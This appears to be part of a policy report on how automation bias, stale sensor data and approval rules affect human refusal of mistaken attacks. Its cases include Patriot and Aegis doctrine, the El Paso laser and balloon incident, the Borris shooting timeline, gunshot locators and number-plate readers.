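More time does not help an operator who can only look at the software's conclusion again. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that this problem gets worse when agents built on large language models combine the sensor data. Such an agent can choose which sensors to use, decide when it has enough evidence, and settle conflicts between readings.

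In one of Davidovic's examples, a radar measures a vehicle at 45 miles per hour and a camera measures 38. The agent treats these as readings of the same vehicle, taken at different angles and with different delays. That may well be right, but the officer who approves an attack sees one vehicle and may never learn that the readings differed. Davidovic concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use these agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal operations under current and foreseeable conditions. She considers a ban but thinks it unrealistic.

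It is unclear how widely such agents are used. Davidovic knows of no public evidence that Lattice, a command system made by the American company Anduril, has one at its core. But she quotes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which calls for agents to help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Older trackers also filter data, since every symbol on a radar screen results from decisions about which echoes belong together. But engineers can test a fixed rule, such as a 340-metre gate, and tell the crew when it fails, whereas an agent may treat the same two readings differently in another context. Davidovic is right that approving the agent's conclusion is a weak check, but the operator can still have a source that bypasses the agent, such as the radar's own height reading, a camera picture, a list of expected flights, or a voice line to the controllers guiding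 friendly aircraft home.

Suppose the software labels one friendly aircraft in 100 as hostile. An operator who sees only the label will approve nearly all of these mistakes. If a second source shows the operator four out of five of them, the rate falls to one in 500.

### Experiments on automation bias

*The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, examines a job the US Navy was then creating, redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. One strike could involve 128 missiles, and when a new target appeared, the operator would have to choose one to divert. The researchers thought a computer should search for missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, because the search follows fixed rules and would overwhelm a person. They were less sure that it should make the final choice, because the operator may know something the computer doesn't, such as an intelligence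 warning that another target will soon appear.

To test how much help a computer should give with that choice, the researchers gave 64 university students printed sketches of a decision table. One version contained only data about the missiles, and the other also marked suggested solutions with icons. Each student had about an hour and a half of training, passed a quiz that six others failed, and then completed two trials. More automation did not necessarily improve performance and could cause automation bias, so the researchers kept it to a minimum for this decision. A paper test with students can reveal a risk in a design, but it does not show how often Navy operators would make the same mistake.

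Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants classified aircraft as their own country's or an adversary's, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. The measure of background was weak, though, because four-fifths of it came from self-reported familiarity and experience, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered the questions on AI knowledge correctly.

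In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant judged ten aircraft by the shape of their wings and tails and had 7 or 10 seconds for each. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

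In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer from the picture, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right, about half of the total. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers estimated 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex and AI background. These estimates are more useful to a designer who wants to know how often a person will follow a machine's mistake, but they leave out people who had made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice.

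The researchers suggest that military training explains the difference but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. In untimed practice they classified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians classified 52 percent correctly, barely better than chance on a two-choice task. People who are guessing have little reason to reject advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the civilians also took the survey three years earlier than the cadets.

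Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure is doubtful. The AI was right about half the time, so cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice, although they could identify most of the aircraft themselves. The count probably includes trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change, which makes it poor evidence that people refuse good advice.

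Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still in testing. Both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often, so the description alone caused the difference. A crew told that its system has passed all its tests may become less careful in the same way.

The experiment measured whether people followed wrong advice but did not measure omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Staff may have made this kind of error before the Minab strike. Experience does not necessarily prevent it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones.

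*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes an online experiment in which some participants saw the AI's advice before answering and others only afterwards. Under time pressure, those who saw it first answered faster but over-relied on it more often. Asking operators for their own judgment before showing them the advice therefore uses some of the 50 seconds, but makes that judgment more independent.

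According to Borghoff and colleagues, Hermanns and Teubner (2026) found that time pressure made people worse at telling correct AI answers from faulty ones, especially when the task was complex or the AI unreliable. Nitzl and colleagues (2025), however, found that AI assistance improved the assessments of military intelligence analysts working under time pressure and brought their probability estimates closer to those of experts, though it helped less when the information was ambiguous or contradictory. The findings are compatible if an aid helps hurried people when its data are good and misleads them when its data are bad, as when a sensor reading is late or misplaced.

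### How the Army and the Navy used similar machines

Organisations also influence whether operators refuse. CSET compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which offer nearly the same modes.

The Army's 2002 guidance for the Patriot made automatic engagement the default because ballistic missiles leave little time to decide. Critics said the training consisted of rote drills instead of practice in judgment. The Patriot's reputation from the 1991 war added to the operators' trust in it. In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track, so the human approval that many people want to require did not prevent the mistake.

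The Navy relied more on its crews. Several trained sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the IFF could be faulty and advised sending aircraft to look at an unknown contact. But it also told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct reply. That instruction undermines the warning, because a crew with little time and a broken IFF would treat every friendly aircraft as an enemy.

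The *Vincennes* shot down an airliner under the Navy's approach, and the *Gettysburg* shot down an American jet after CSET had published its comparison of the two services. We can't tell from a few accidents which service had the better policy, because the two faced different threats. But the accidents show that neither a default that favours the machine nor a crew with more authority is enough to prevent mistaken shootdowns.

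### Three ways to keep a person in control

A person can approve each attack (in the loop), hold a veto (on the loop), or set limits on area and time before the weapon starts. These forms of control differ most in what happens when the person does nothing.

| Form of control | If the person does nothing | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each attack | The weapon does not fire | Threats are too fast or too many, or the radio link is lost |
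| Supervising with a veto | The weapon fires | The person is inattentive or the stop command comes too late |
| Limiting area and time in advance | The weapon continues until the limit | Friendly forces enter the area after the decision |

Cummings and Guerlain use a ten-level scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. The choice between these two levels matters only when the person cannot finish checking in time.

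Suppose the software flags 100 tracks as hostile, and the operator runs out of time on 20 of them but judges the other 80 correctly.

| Flagged tracks that are really hostile | Threats let through under approval | Friends hit under a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 18 | 2 |
| 99% | 19.8 | 0.2 |

If hitting a friend is nine times as bad as letting a threat through, firing only with a person's approval and firing unless a person vetoes it do equal expected harm when 90 percent of flagged tracks are hostile. The same threshold applies to automatic firing. The system should require approval below that threshold, but a veto does less harm above it, as in a mass attack. A commander who switches from approval to veto is in effect claiming that more than 90 percent of flagged tracks are threats, and should be able to explain why.

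Approval depends on a working link between the weapon and the person, so a drone that needs permission cannot attack after it loses its radio link. That protects friendly forces, but it lets an enemy stop the drone by jamming the link.

Supervision depends on attention, and people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. CSET reports, for example, that the American road-safety regulator linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot and concluded that Autopilot's design did not keep drivers sufficiently engaged. Tesla changed the software of two million cars in December 2023, and four months later the regulator began investigating whether the change had worked. A radar operator has fewer distractions than a driver, but may go for months without seeing a wrong label.

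Limits set in advance suit a weapon that nobody can contact or that has to react within seconds. The person's judgment can then become outdated, just as sensor data can. If friendly aircraft cross an area on average once every ten hours, at random times, the chance that one enters is about 2.5 percent during a 15-minute permission and 45 percent during a six-hour one. A fighter can cover 50 kilometres in 200 seconds, so a commander who checked for aircraft only out to that distance cannot rely on the check after 200 seconds. Expiry times for approvals address this only if the commander's staff can also cancel a permission early.

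Airliners show two ways for a computer to limit a person. Airbus builds in hard limits that pilots cannot exceed, while Boeing's systems warn pilots but let them proceed. CSET considers both approaches successful when the manufacturer applies them consistently and explains them to crews. For weapons, a hard limit makes sense where the evidence against firing is strong, for example when the target has just given a valid military IFF reply. A designer can combine this limit with human refusal, so that the system blocks the shot even if the operator wants to fire, and the operator can still refuse to fire when the system recommends it.

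### Displays and training

An operator with 50 seconds to decide should not have to work out how old the evidence is. The display can show the seconds since the last real observation beside each track, and draw a circle around the symbol to show how far off the position may be. For the fighter in a 3 g turn, the circle would have a radius of about 370 metres when the data are 4 seconds old and about 1,100 metres at 8 seconds. If a second aircraft is inside the circle, the operator can see that the label might belong to either one.

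Next to the label, the display should show when the track was last identified and whether the ship's own IFF is working. When sources conflict, it should show the conflict, not only the source the system chose. A countdown of the time left to decide would help the operator choose whether to check again or decide immediately, though it may also add pressure.

Too much information can do as much harm as too little. In 2009 ice on an Air France airliner caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. According to CSET, so many alerts followed that the crew could hardly recognise what was happening, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into the Atlantic. A weapon's display should probably show only the age of the data, any conflict between sources and the time left to refuse at first, with the rest available on request.

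Morrison, Kelly and colleagues tested experienced naval officers in busy simulated operations near a coast and found that existing displays supported them poorly and that they periodically lost track of the situation. Experts reason by recognising familiar situations and looking for an explanation that fits the evidence, and the researchers built a prototype to support this. A display built on this principle could list the evidence both for and against a label.

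None of the experiments on automation bias tested whether showing the age of data makes operators refuse more wrong targets. Pilots have misread weather images that were labelled with their age, so showing the age is not enough. Crews also have to practise asking for a new observation when a track has expired.

Accurate software makes it harder to train operators to refuse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If a system mislabels one track in 1,000 and an operator judges 200 a year, the operator will see about one mistake every five years. A simulator can include 20 wrong labels among 200, so operators can practise finding them and refusing to act on them.

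A short course may not be enough. If Horowitz and Kahn are right, people who know a little about AI are the most likely to trust it too much. CSET recommends standards that users must meet before they operate a system, and requalification where needed after the system changes. Tesla's 2023 update came without training or certification, and drivers could skip the written summary. After a battery's software changes, its crew should not return to duty with only an optional written summary.

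Refusal also depends on how superiors react to it. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation, rather than the individual operator's bias, is responsible for the resulting errors. An operator who is marked down as slow for correctly holding fire in an exercise will probably not hold fire again.

### Stopping a weapon after launch

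Some weapons let a person refuse even after launch. An operator may be able to order a missile with a radio link to destroy itself or turn away. Missiles that home in on reflections of the launching side's radar lose their guidance if that radar stops transmitting. An ordinary satellite-guided bomb has no such link, so a person can refuse only before its release.

An interceptor that flies for 30 seconds leaves little time to call it off after launch. Suppose someone needs 5 seconds to recognise a mistake, 5 to pass on the order and 3 to send it, and the missile must turn away at least 2 seconds before impact. That adds up to 15 seconds, so only information that arrives in the first 15 seconds of flight can save the aircraft. This is less than a third of the time the operator had before launch. The person watching for mistakes also needs a control that turns the missile away directly, because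 relaying the order through several people would use up the time.

A cruise missile allows much more time, since it can fly for over an hour. The Navy planned for the new Tomahawk to circle until an operator gave it a target, which Cummings and Guerlain describe as a new layer of human control. The operator needs a safe place to send a missile that has lost its target. Diverting it to another target is a new decision, and the operator may have only minutes to check the record of a place nobody had planned to attack.

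The designer also has to decide what the weapon does if the link fails after launch. A weapon attacking a fixed site can usually abort and go to a safe area, since the site will still be there later. An interceptor protecting a ship from a confirmed missile should probably continue. The designer has to plan how a weapon aborts, because self-destruction over a town can injure people on the ground.

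An abort option can make crews less careful before launch. Suppose a crew that used to fire at tracks with a 90 percent chance of being hostile now accepts 80 percent, because it expects to be able to call the missile back. Among 100 launches, the number aimed at friends rises from 10 to 20. The abort system would have to stop 10 of those 20 missiles to bring the risk back to its old level. Commanders should set the firing threshold as if no abort were possible.

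### What the rules require

American policy does not require a person to approve each attack. Besides the limits on time and area discussed earlier, the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements are close to the conditions for a real refusal, but they do not include a minimum time to decide. The revision the president ordered in June 2026 was due by 3 September.

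A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Under the group's provisional text of May 2025, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, states are to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The group was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026, and before then its talks had produced agreed principles but no binding rule. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision, and a new protocol would bind only the states that join it.

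By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a separate political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding. Davidovic notes that the UN talks and REAIM, a series of international meetings on military AI, both call for human judgment before or when forces deploy a weapon. A commander who sets good limits in advance could therefore satisfy much of this language without seeing any individual target.

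### Should a person approve every attack?

Supporters of a strict rule want a person to decide on every target. They argue that the duty to cancel an unlawful attack means little if nobody can notice that the attack is unlawful. They also worry that a wrong rule in software can repeat the same mistake in every battery that runs it, while a tired operator makes one mistake at a time. Finally, they argue that a named person who approved an attack can be held responsible for it afterwards.

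Opponents reply that requiring approval gets people killed when a defence must act fast. An operator has no time to approve a shot at the 600-metre-per-second missile, so if approval is required, the missile hits. In a raid of ten, a person with 5 seconds per target adds delay and very little judgment. Opponents can also point to 2003, when operators approved attacks on friendly aircraft.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has taken a position between these two since 2021. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and effective supervision by people who can intervene in time.

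The time available for a decision settles part of the dispute. A person has hours or years to approve an attack on a building, so speed is no reason to skip the check, and commanders who skip it are saving effort. A large drone that radar detects 30 kilometres away leaves about nine minutes. Human approval conflicts with defence only against fast missiles, mass attacks and objects that appear at short range. Opponents of a strict rule are right that a person often cannot approve each launch in these cases, but a person can still decide when to turn the automatic mode on and off and where it applies.

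The two sides still disagree about how often defenders face attacks too fast for a person to review, and about whether defenders also use an exception made for those attacks when they have more time, as the Army did with the Patriot. Neither side has published a count of decisions sorted by how much time was available. Armed forces could compile one from their exercise records, and it would show how many launches a strict rule would prevent.

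The time available also depends on what a government buys. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from an American advocacy group, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and that certification should examine them before a contract is signed. The first claim is too strong for displays, which software updates can improve, but it is mostly right about time. Training cannot give a crew more time than the radar's range allows. To give an operator 50 seconds against a missile travelling at 600 metres per second, with the same interceptor and delays, the defence has to detect it at 60 kilometres instead of 30.

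## Using the same checks at borders, bases and in cities

Away from the battlefield there is usually more time to check, because a small drone or a suspicious car is much slower than a missile. But nearly everything the sensors detect is harmless, so, as with silent IFF tracks, even a small error rate makes many of the alarms false. If a border radar detects 10 smugglers' drones in a week among 990 birds, balloons and hobby drones, mistaking 1 percent of the harmless objects for smugglers' drones makes about half of the alarms false.

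Airliners and ambulance helicopters share the sky with small drones, which carry no military IFF. American rules require most drones to broadcast their identity and position through a system called Remote ID. But a drone that broadcasts nothing may be old, homemade, faulty or hostile, and balloons don't use Remote ID.

The information needed for these checks often belongs to another agency. In Denmark, the police are in charge of drone incidents at civil airports. Soldiers who help them need police powers before they may use force, and the defence minister must approve those powers, according to the Danish Defence Command's *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026). The police, the armed forces and civil air traffic control can each hold some of the information.

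### The balloon at El Paso

Late on 10 February 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered the airspace around El Paso, Texas, closed for ten days, but reopened it within hours. NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) cites an unnamed official who said that the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use a laser against a suspected drug cartel drone, and that the target now appeared to be a mylar party balloon.

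Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy instead publicly blamed a cartel drone and wrote that "the threat has been neutralized". Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, said that this was not what Congress had heard. The balloon explanation is probably right, although it comes from unnamed officials. Several news organisations reported it from their own sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it.

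The Independent's *How a party balloon sparked a feud between the FAA and Pentagon* reports that officials had told the FAA the laser would be used at some point in a ten-day window. Border officers then fired it without informing the FAA, according to The New York Times, which the article cites. Such notice is nearly useless to air traffic controllers, who cannot keep aircraft away from a shot lasting seconds if they know only the ten-day window. A laser beam also continues past its target, so a crew has to check the sky behind the target as well as the target itself.

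The FAA responded just as crudely, closing a circle of airspace with a 10-nautical-mile radius from the ground to about 18,000 feet. Medical flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away.

A simple check of its motion against the wind would have raised doubts about the balloon, because a balloon has no engine and drifts with the wind. If a radar's position readings are off by about 20 metres, a speed calculated from two readings 10 seconds apart is off by about 2.8 metres per second, which is too imprecise to tell a drifting balloon from a slow drone. With readings a minute apart, the error falls to about 0.5 metres per second. An object that matches the wind for a minute might still be a drone, but the match is a good reason to point a camera at it before firing.

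Later in February, a military laser reportedly shot down a drone that belonged to CBP. *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico* (Ding, 2026), an Associated Press report, confirms that lasers led the FAA to close Texas airspace twice within a month, though it does not establish what the second laser hit. If the report about the drone is correct, the harm was self-inflicted and among the easiest to prevent, since the government knew where its own drone was.

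The Pentagon and the FAA agreed in March to test the lasers together. By late August the military was using them on the border again, and it disabled three drones in the Rio Grande Valley. Officials did not at first say whether the drones were in American or Mexican airspace (Corpi, 2026, *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border*).

In September military officials claimed to have downed 11 drones in less than two weeks and reported a 75 percent drop in drones probing the border, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. The laser may be deterring smugglers, but they may also have moved elsewhere, and two weeks is a short time. The military would have to recover the wreckage or publish camera images to establish how many of the 11 drones were correctly identified.

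On 16 October the government barred unauthorised drones up to 400 feet above the ground near the border (Lopez, 2026, *New temporary drone restriction set for U.S.-Mexico border*). The restricted strip extends 1.15 miles (one nautical mile) north of the border. *El Paso drone operators impacted by new FAA drone restrictions* (Gallegos, 2026) describes its effect on local operators. If operators obey, a larger share of the remaining drones will be hostile, so an alarm is more likely to indicate a real threat. The rule does nothing about balloons, and a drone flying at 20 metres per second crosses the strip in about 93 seconds, which leaves little time for agencies to check with each other.

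### The time of firing at Borris

On 28 September 2025, soldiers at Borris, a Danish army camp and shooting range, fired 43 rifle shots at what they took to be a drone. They were guarding Ukrainian trainees, and drones had been reported over Danish airports and bases for about a week. The officer on duty ordered them to fire, and they aimed by eye. No machine aimed or fired, but the case raises the same question as an automated one, which is whether the evidence about an object comes from the right moment.

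In its June 2026 account, the Defence Command said the shots were fired at about 20:20. It checked air traffic for that time, so the result depended on the time being correct. It found no relevant flights over Borris and concluded that the soldiers had probably not fired at a crewed aircraft.

At the end of June the Danish broadcaster TV 2 published a neighbour's message saying that soldiers had just shot at a plane. Martinsen (2026) reports in *Bombe i dronesag* that the neighbour sent it at 20:09, 11 minutes before the official time of firing. The army reopened the case and on 1 October changed the official time of the shots to between 20:06 and 20:08. The table combines the old and new evidence.

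| Time | Event | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|
| About 20:05 | An employee sees a flying object, and a flight-tracking website shows an airliner | June account |
| 20:06 | A soldier records a video and thinks the shots came just after it | October account |
| 20:07:57 | Someone makes a phone call, probably after the shots | Phone company's records |
| 20:09 | A neighbour writes that soldiers have just shot at a plane | The message itself |
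| About 20:15 | Soldiers in several places see an object at 150 to 200 metres | June account |
| About 20:20 | Soldiers fire | June account, now withdrawn |

The airliner, a propeller aircraft of the Norwegian company Widerøe, was passing over the range when the neighbours heard shots. It was nearby if the soldiers fired at 20:07, but by 20:20 it would have flown about another 94 kilometres, assuming a speed of 120 metres per second.

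The new time also removes the gap between the two sightings. In June the Defence Command described an airliner at 20:05 and a separate object over the camp ten minutes later. If the soldiers fired by 20:08, either a drone and an airliner were in view within about three minutes of each other, or there was only one object.

Without a measured distance, a large, fast, distant object can look the same to the eye as a small, slow, close one. According to B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (2026), the airliner came no closer than about 2,700 metres to the soldiers. At that distance, a 27-metre wingspan, roughly right for such an aircraft, looks as wide as a 1.75-metre drone does at 175 metres. An airliner flying at 120 metres per second would also seem to cross the sky as fast as that drone flying at about 8 metres per second.

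Other descriptions of the object conflict. Documents obtained by the Danish broadcaster DR describe a propeller-driven, fixed-wing object with white, green and red lights, which matches the airliner, according to MTV Uutiset's *DR*, a Finnish news report. But witnesses said the object filled most or all of a rifle sight. In a typical combat sight with a 7-degree field of view, the airliner would have filled less than a tenth of the width. An object 175 metres away would have had to be about 20 metres wide to fill the sight, so the witnesses' account does not fit a small drone either.

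The army maintains that the soldiers fired at drones, in a completely different direction from the airliner. Its chief, Peter Boysen, apologised for the wrong time. Swissinfo's Spanish-language report, *Las Fuerzas Armadas danesas admiten fallos en un informe sobre incursiones*, quotes the military as saying, more cautiously, that it could not rule out that the shots overlapped with the aircraft's passage. The revised evidence makes it much more plausible than it was in June that the soldiers fired at the airliner, but does not prove it. The direction of fire would be the best test, and the army's claim about it appears to depend on the soldiers' memories.

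The army also argues that the airliner was never in danger, because the ammunition could reach a height of only about 1,900 metres and the aircraft was at 2,100. That argument applies only to this incident, because the Danish forces also have automatic cannon and missiles for use against drones, and a crew firing those could not rely on the shots falling short of an aircraft.

The army command had already settled on 20:06 to 20:08 before its first report in November 2025, but that report gave 20:20. The revised report does not explain why. The correct time was in the organisation's own records while the Defence Command was using the wrong one to clear the soldiers.

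The sighting at Borris was one of many uncertain ones. The Danish forces logged nearly 200 reports in two weeks, of varying quality, and the Defence Command thinks it very likely that some did not involve drones. The number of reports rose as the command sent out more soldiers to look. The command also did not know clearly how many drones normally flew over its bases, so it could not tell how unusual the reports were.

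At first every report was headed "drone incident", even when nobody had validated the sighting. On 29 September, the day after the shooting, the forces changed the heading to "report of air observation", and they began grading the reports the next day. The new heading is better because it leaves open whether the object was a drone. The Defence Command also concluded that it lacked equipment to measure the distance to objects, which the soldiers at Borris needed most.

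### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 a drone hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding dozens. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cites two unnamed officials who said the next day that the attacking drone had flown in low while an American drone was returning. They said nobody tried to shoot it down, possibly because the base confused the two drones.

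This account was preliminary. The Washington Post reported within days that the drone had probably flown too low for the base to detect, and that Tower 22 relied on electronic jamming and had no weapon that could shoot a drone down. The early account is therefore weak evidence that the base misidentified the drone.

The remedy depends on whether the base saw the attacking drone. If it saw both drones and confused them, a count could have exposed the mistake, because one expected drone cannot account for two tracks. Operators should have to match each returning drone to one track, rather than assume that every track is a returning drone. If the base never saw the attacker, neither a count nor better identification would have helped, and it needed sensors that could detect low-flying objects.

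### Gunshot locators

In cities, similar systems send police officers instead of firing. A false alarm is less dangerous there because a person can still look before acting. But officers arrive expecting a gunman or a car thief, and automation bias can lead them into an armed encounter based on the machine's mistake.

A gunshot locator uses microphones on rooftops and lamp posts. The sound of a shot reaches each one at a slightly different time, and software calculates the source from the differences. Sound travels about 343 metres per second, so a clock error of a hundredth of a second shifts a calculated distance by about 3.4 metres. Echoes from buildings cause larger errors. ShotSpotter, the best-known American system, sends its recordings to a human reviewer and aims to alert police within about a minute, with a location accurate to about 25 metres.

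That accuracy applies to where the sound came from, not to where the shooter is when the police arrive. Someone who walks away at 1.5 metres per second can be 450 metres away after five minutes. The shooter could then be anywhere in an area more than 300 times as large as a circle with a 25-metre radius, so being near the marked point does not by itself make a passer-by a suspect.

Chicago's inspector general reviewed 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime after 9.1 percent of them. New York City's comptroller reported in 2024 that the city's police had confirmed a shooting after 13 percent of the 940 alerts they responded to in June 2023.

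The company behind ShotSpotter claims an accuracy of 97 percent, but it counts alerts differently from the auditors. Auditors count an alert as confirmed only if officers find evidence, so they can miss real gunfire when the gunman hits no one and picks up the cartridge cases. The company relies on police forces to report errors, so an alert that leads nowhere counts as correct unless somebody complains. The true share of real gunshots lies somewhere between the two figures, and neither method can determine it. The audit figure is more useful to an officer on the way to an alert because it predicts what the officer is likely to find.

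The Chicago audit also found that some officers used an area's history of alerts as part of their reason for stopping or searching people there. This applies old data to the wrong people, since an alert last month is not evidence about someone on the same street tonight. Fireworks may also have set off some of those alerts.

In January 2024 a Chicago officer responding to an alert fired at a boy who had been setting off fireworks, according to the city's police oversight office. Nobody was hurt. The machine's only action was to issue the alert, but that alert both sent the officer there and shaped what he expected to find.

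A murder case shows how a correct location can become misleading. Chicago prosecutors charged Michael Williams in 2020, partly because of a ShotSpotter alert. His lawyers pointed out that the original alert gave an address about a mile from the supposed scene. The company replied that its coordinates had been right throughout, and that the address was the official one for the large park containing the point. Prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence after Williams had spent about 11 months in jail. Whoever is right about the rest, an address is a poor substitute for map coordinates with a margin of error.

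American courts have treated gunshot alerts as one piece of evidence among several. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld a police stop of the only car leaving a street minutes after an alert. The officer also knew of emergency calls about the shooting, and the judges doubted that a single alert would have been enough to justify the stop.

### Number-plate readers and old lists

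A number-plate reader photographs passing cars, converts each plate to text and compares it with a list of wanted vehicles. Nearly every car is harmless here too. In 2020 California's state auditor found that 99.9 percent of the 320 million images held by the Los Angeles police showed vehicles that were not on a wanted list when they were photographed.

Misreads can therefore make up a large share of alerts. In a trial in Vallejo, California, with results published in 2018, they accounted for 37 percent of alerts from fixed cameras.

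The list can also be out of date. If police in a region recover 50 stolen cars a day and take an average of three days to remove each from the list, about 150 recovered cars are on it at any moment, and police could stop the owner of any of them as a suspected thief. Removing the cars within six hours of recovery would cut the number to about 13. A more accurate camera would not prevent these stops, because the error is in the list.

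Three American stops, all of which led to lawsuits or settlements, show how the errors differ.

| Stop | What went wrong | What could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2009 | The camera read a 3 as a 7 | The wanted plate belonged to a truck, and the driver was in a Lexus car |
| Contra Costa County, California, 2018 | Police had recovered the stolen car but, according to the lawsuit, left it on the list | A call to the police force that had listed it |
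| Aurora, Colorado, 2020 | The number matched, but the plate was from another state | The wanted vehicle was a motorcycle from Montana, and the driver was in a family car |

In each case officers drew their guns. In San Francisco they handcuffed the driver, Denise Green, and made her kneel. The officers with the camera could not read the plate in their dark photograph. The sergeant who stopped her had been driving behind her but did not check her plate against the wanted number. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that a jury could find the stop unlawful, and the city later paid $495,000. Aurora paid $1.9 million to Brittney Gilliam and the four girls who were with her.

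The courts have been more forgiving of outdated records than of officers who fail to read the plate themselves. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), police in Alabama arrested a man on a warrant that a neighbouring county had withdrawn five months earlier. A clerk reported the mistake within about 15 minutes, but officers had already searched him and found drugs and a pistol. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence by five votes to four because the error was isolated negligence. The case did not involve a plate reader, but plate readers make the same kind of query thousands of times a day. A rule that tolerates occasional clerical errors therefore gives police forces little reason to keep the lists current.

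### Safeguards that suit peacetime

**A shared air picture.** Counter-drone crews should see civil radar tracks and the positions that airliners broadcast on the same screen as their own sensor data. Someone at Borris checked a flight-tracking website and correctly found an airliner, but they looked only once, on a separate device, and the result was not linked to anything the soldiers could see. Software can repeat the comparison every few seconds. The Danish forces are building a system to combine their drone sensors into one picture, and it will be much more useful if it includes civil traffic.

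Crews and air traffic controllers have to exchange information in both directions. Before each shot, the crew should ask controllers whether the line of fire is clear, and the answer should expire after a minute or so. The controllers' records would then also show when the crew fired, so investigators would not have to reconstruct the time from a video and a phone bill. Some helicopters and light aircraft broadcast nothing, so there may be aircraft in the area even when the civil air traffic picture shows none.

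Every agency that flies drones in the area should enter each flight's area, height and times in a shared list before take-off, and update the entry if the drone stays up longer than planned. The software can then hold fire on any track that matches an entry. Such a list could have protected a CBP drone from a military laser without new equipment on the drone. It doesn't protect a drone whose entry is late or missing. Access should also be limited, since a list of patrol flights would be valuable to smugglers.

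A camera can distinguish a balloon from a drone if it is close enough. But a single camera has the same weakness as the soldiers at Borris, because it shows how large an object looks and not how far away it is. A rangefinder can measure the distance, and two observers can work it out by comparing their lines of sight. If they stand 100 metres apart, those lines differ by about 32 degrees for an object 175 metres away, but only about 2 degrees for an airliner at 2,700 metres. Soldiers in several parts of the Borris camp saw the object, so comparing the directions they were looking in might have shown how far away it was before anyone fired.

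Dispatch rules should require each gunshot alert sent to a patrol car to give the time of the sound, a circle on the map instead of an address, and the share of recent alerts in the city that turned out to be real. "Possible gunshot, one in eight confirmed, four minutes ago" prepares an officer better than "shots fired". When the alert is for a license plate, the officer should check by eye that the number, state and type of vehicle match the entry, and ask the force that made the entry whether it is still valid.

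Police can object that these steps take time while a victim may be bleeding or a thief driving away. Whether they should wait depends on what the alert triggers. As with the firing threshold, if missing a shooting victim is 20 times as bad as a wasted trip, sending a car is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real shooting is above about 5 percent. The audit figures are above that, but far too low to justify searching whoever is standing in the circle. With a suspect car, officers can often follow at a distance while the dispatcher calls the force that listed it. In Alabama that call took about 15 minutes, and an officer who had waited for it would have learned that there was no warrant to act on.

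## Testing the safeguards and investigating failures

A safeguard that has stopped working looks the same to the crew as one that has found nothing wrong, so testers have to create faults on purpose to see whether the safeguards respond. The cheapest tests, which run recorded data through a single system, should come first. Testers can then link several systems together, add real crews, and repeat the tests whenever the software or the site changes.

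### Replaying recorded data

The tester disconnects the launcher and records everything the battery's sensors report during a day of ordinary flying. Friendly aircraft record their own positions, so the tester knows what each echo was. The software then processes the recording as if it were live, first unchanged, then with one fault added at a time.

| Fault added to the recording | Correct response |
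|---|---|
| Reports arrive 10 seconds late with their original time stamps | Tracks past their expiry time lose permission to fire |
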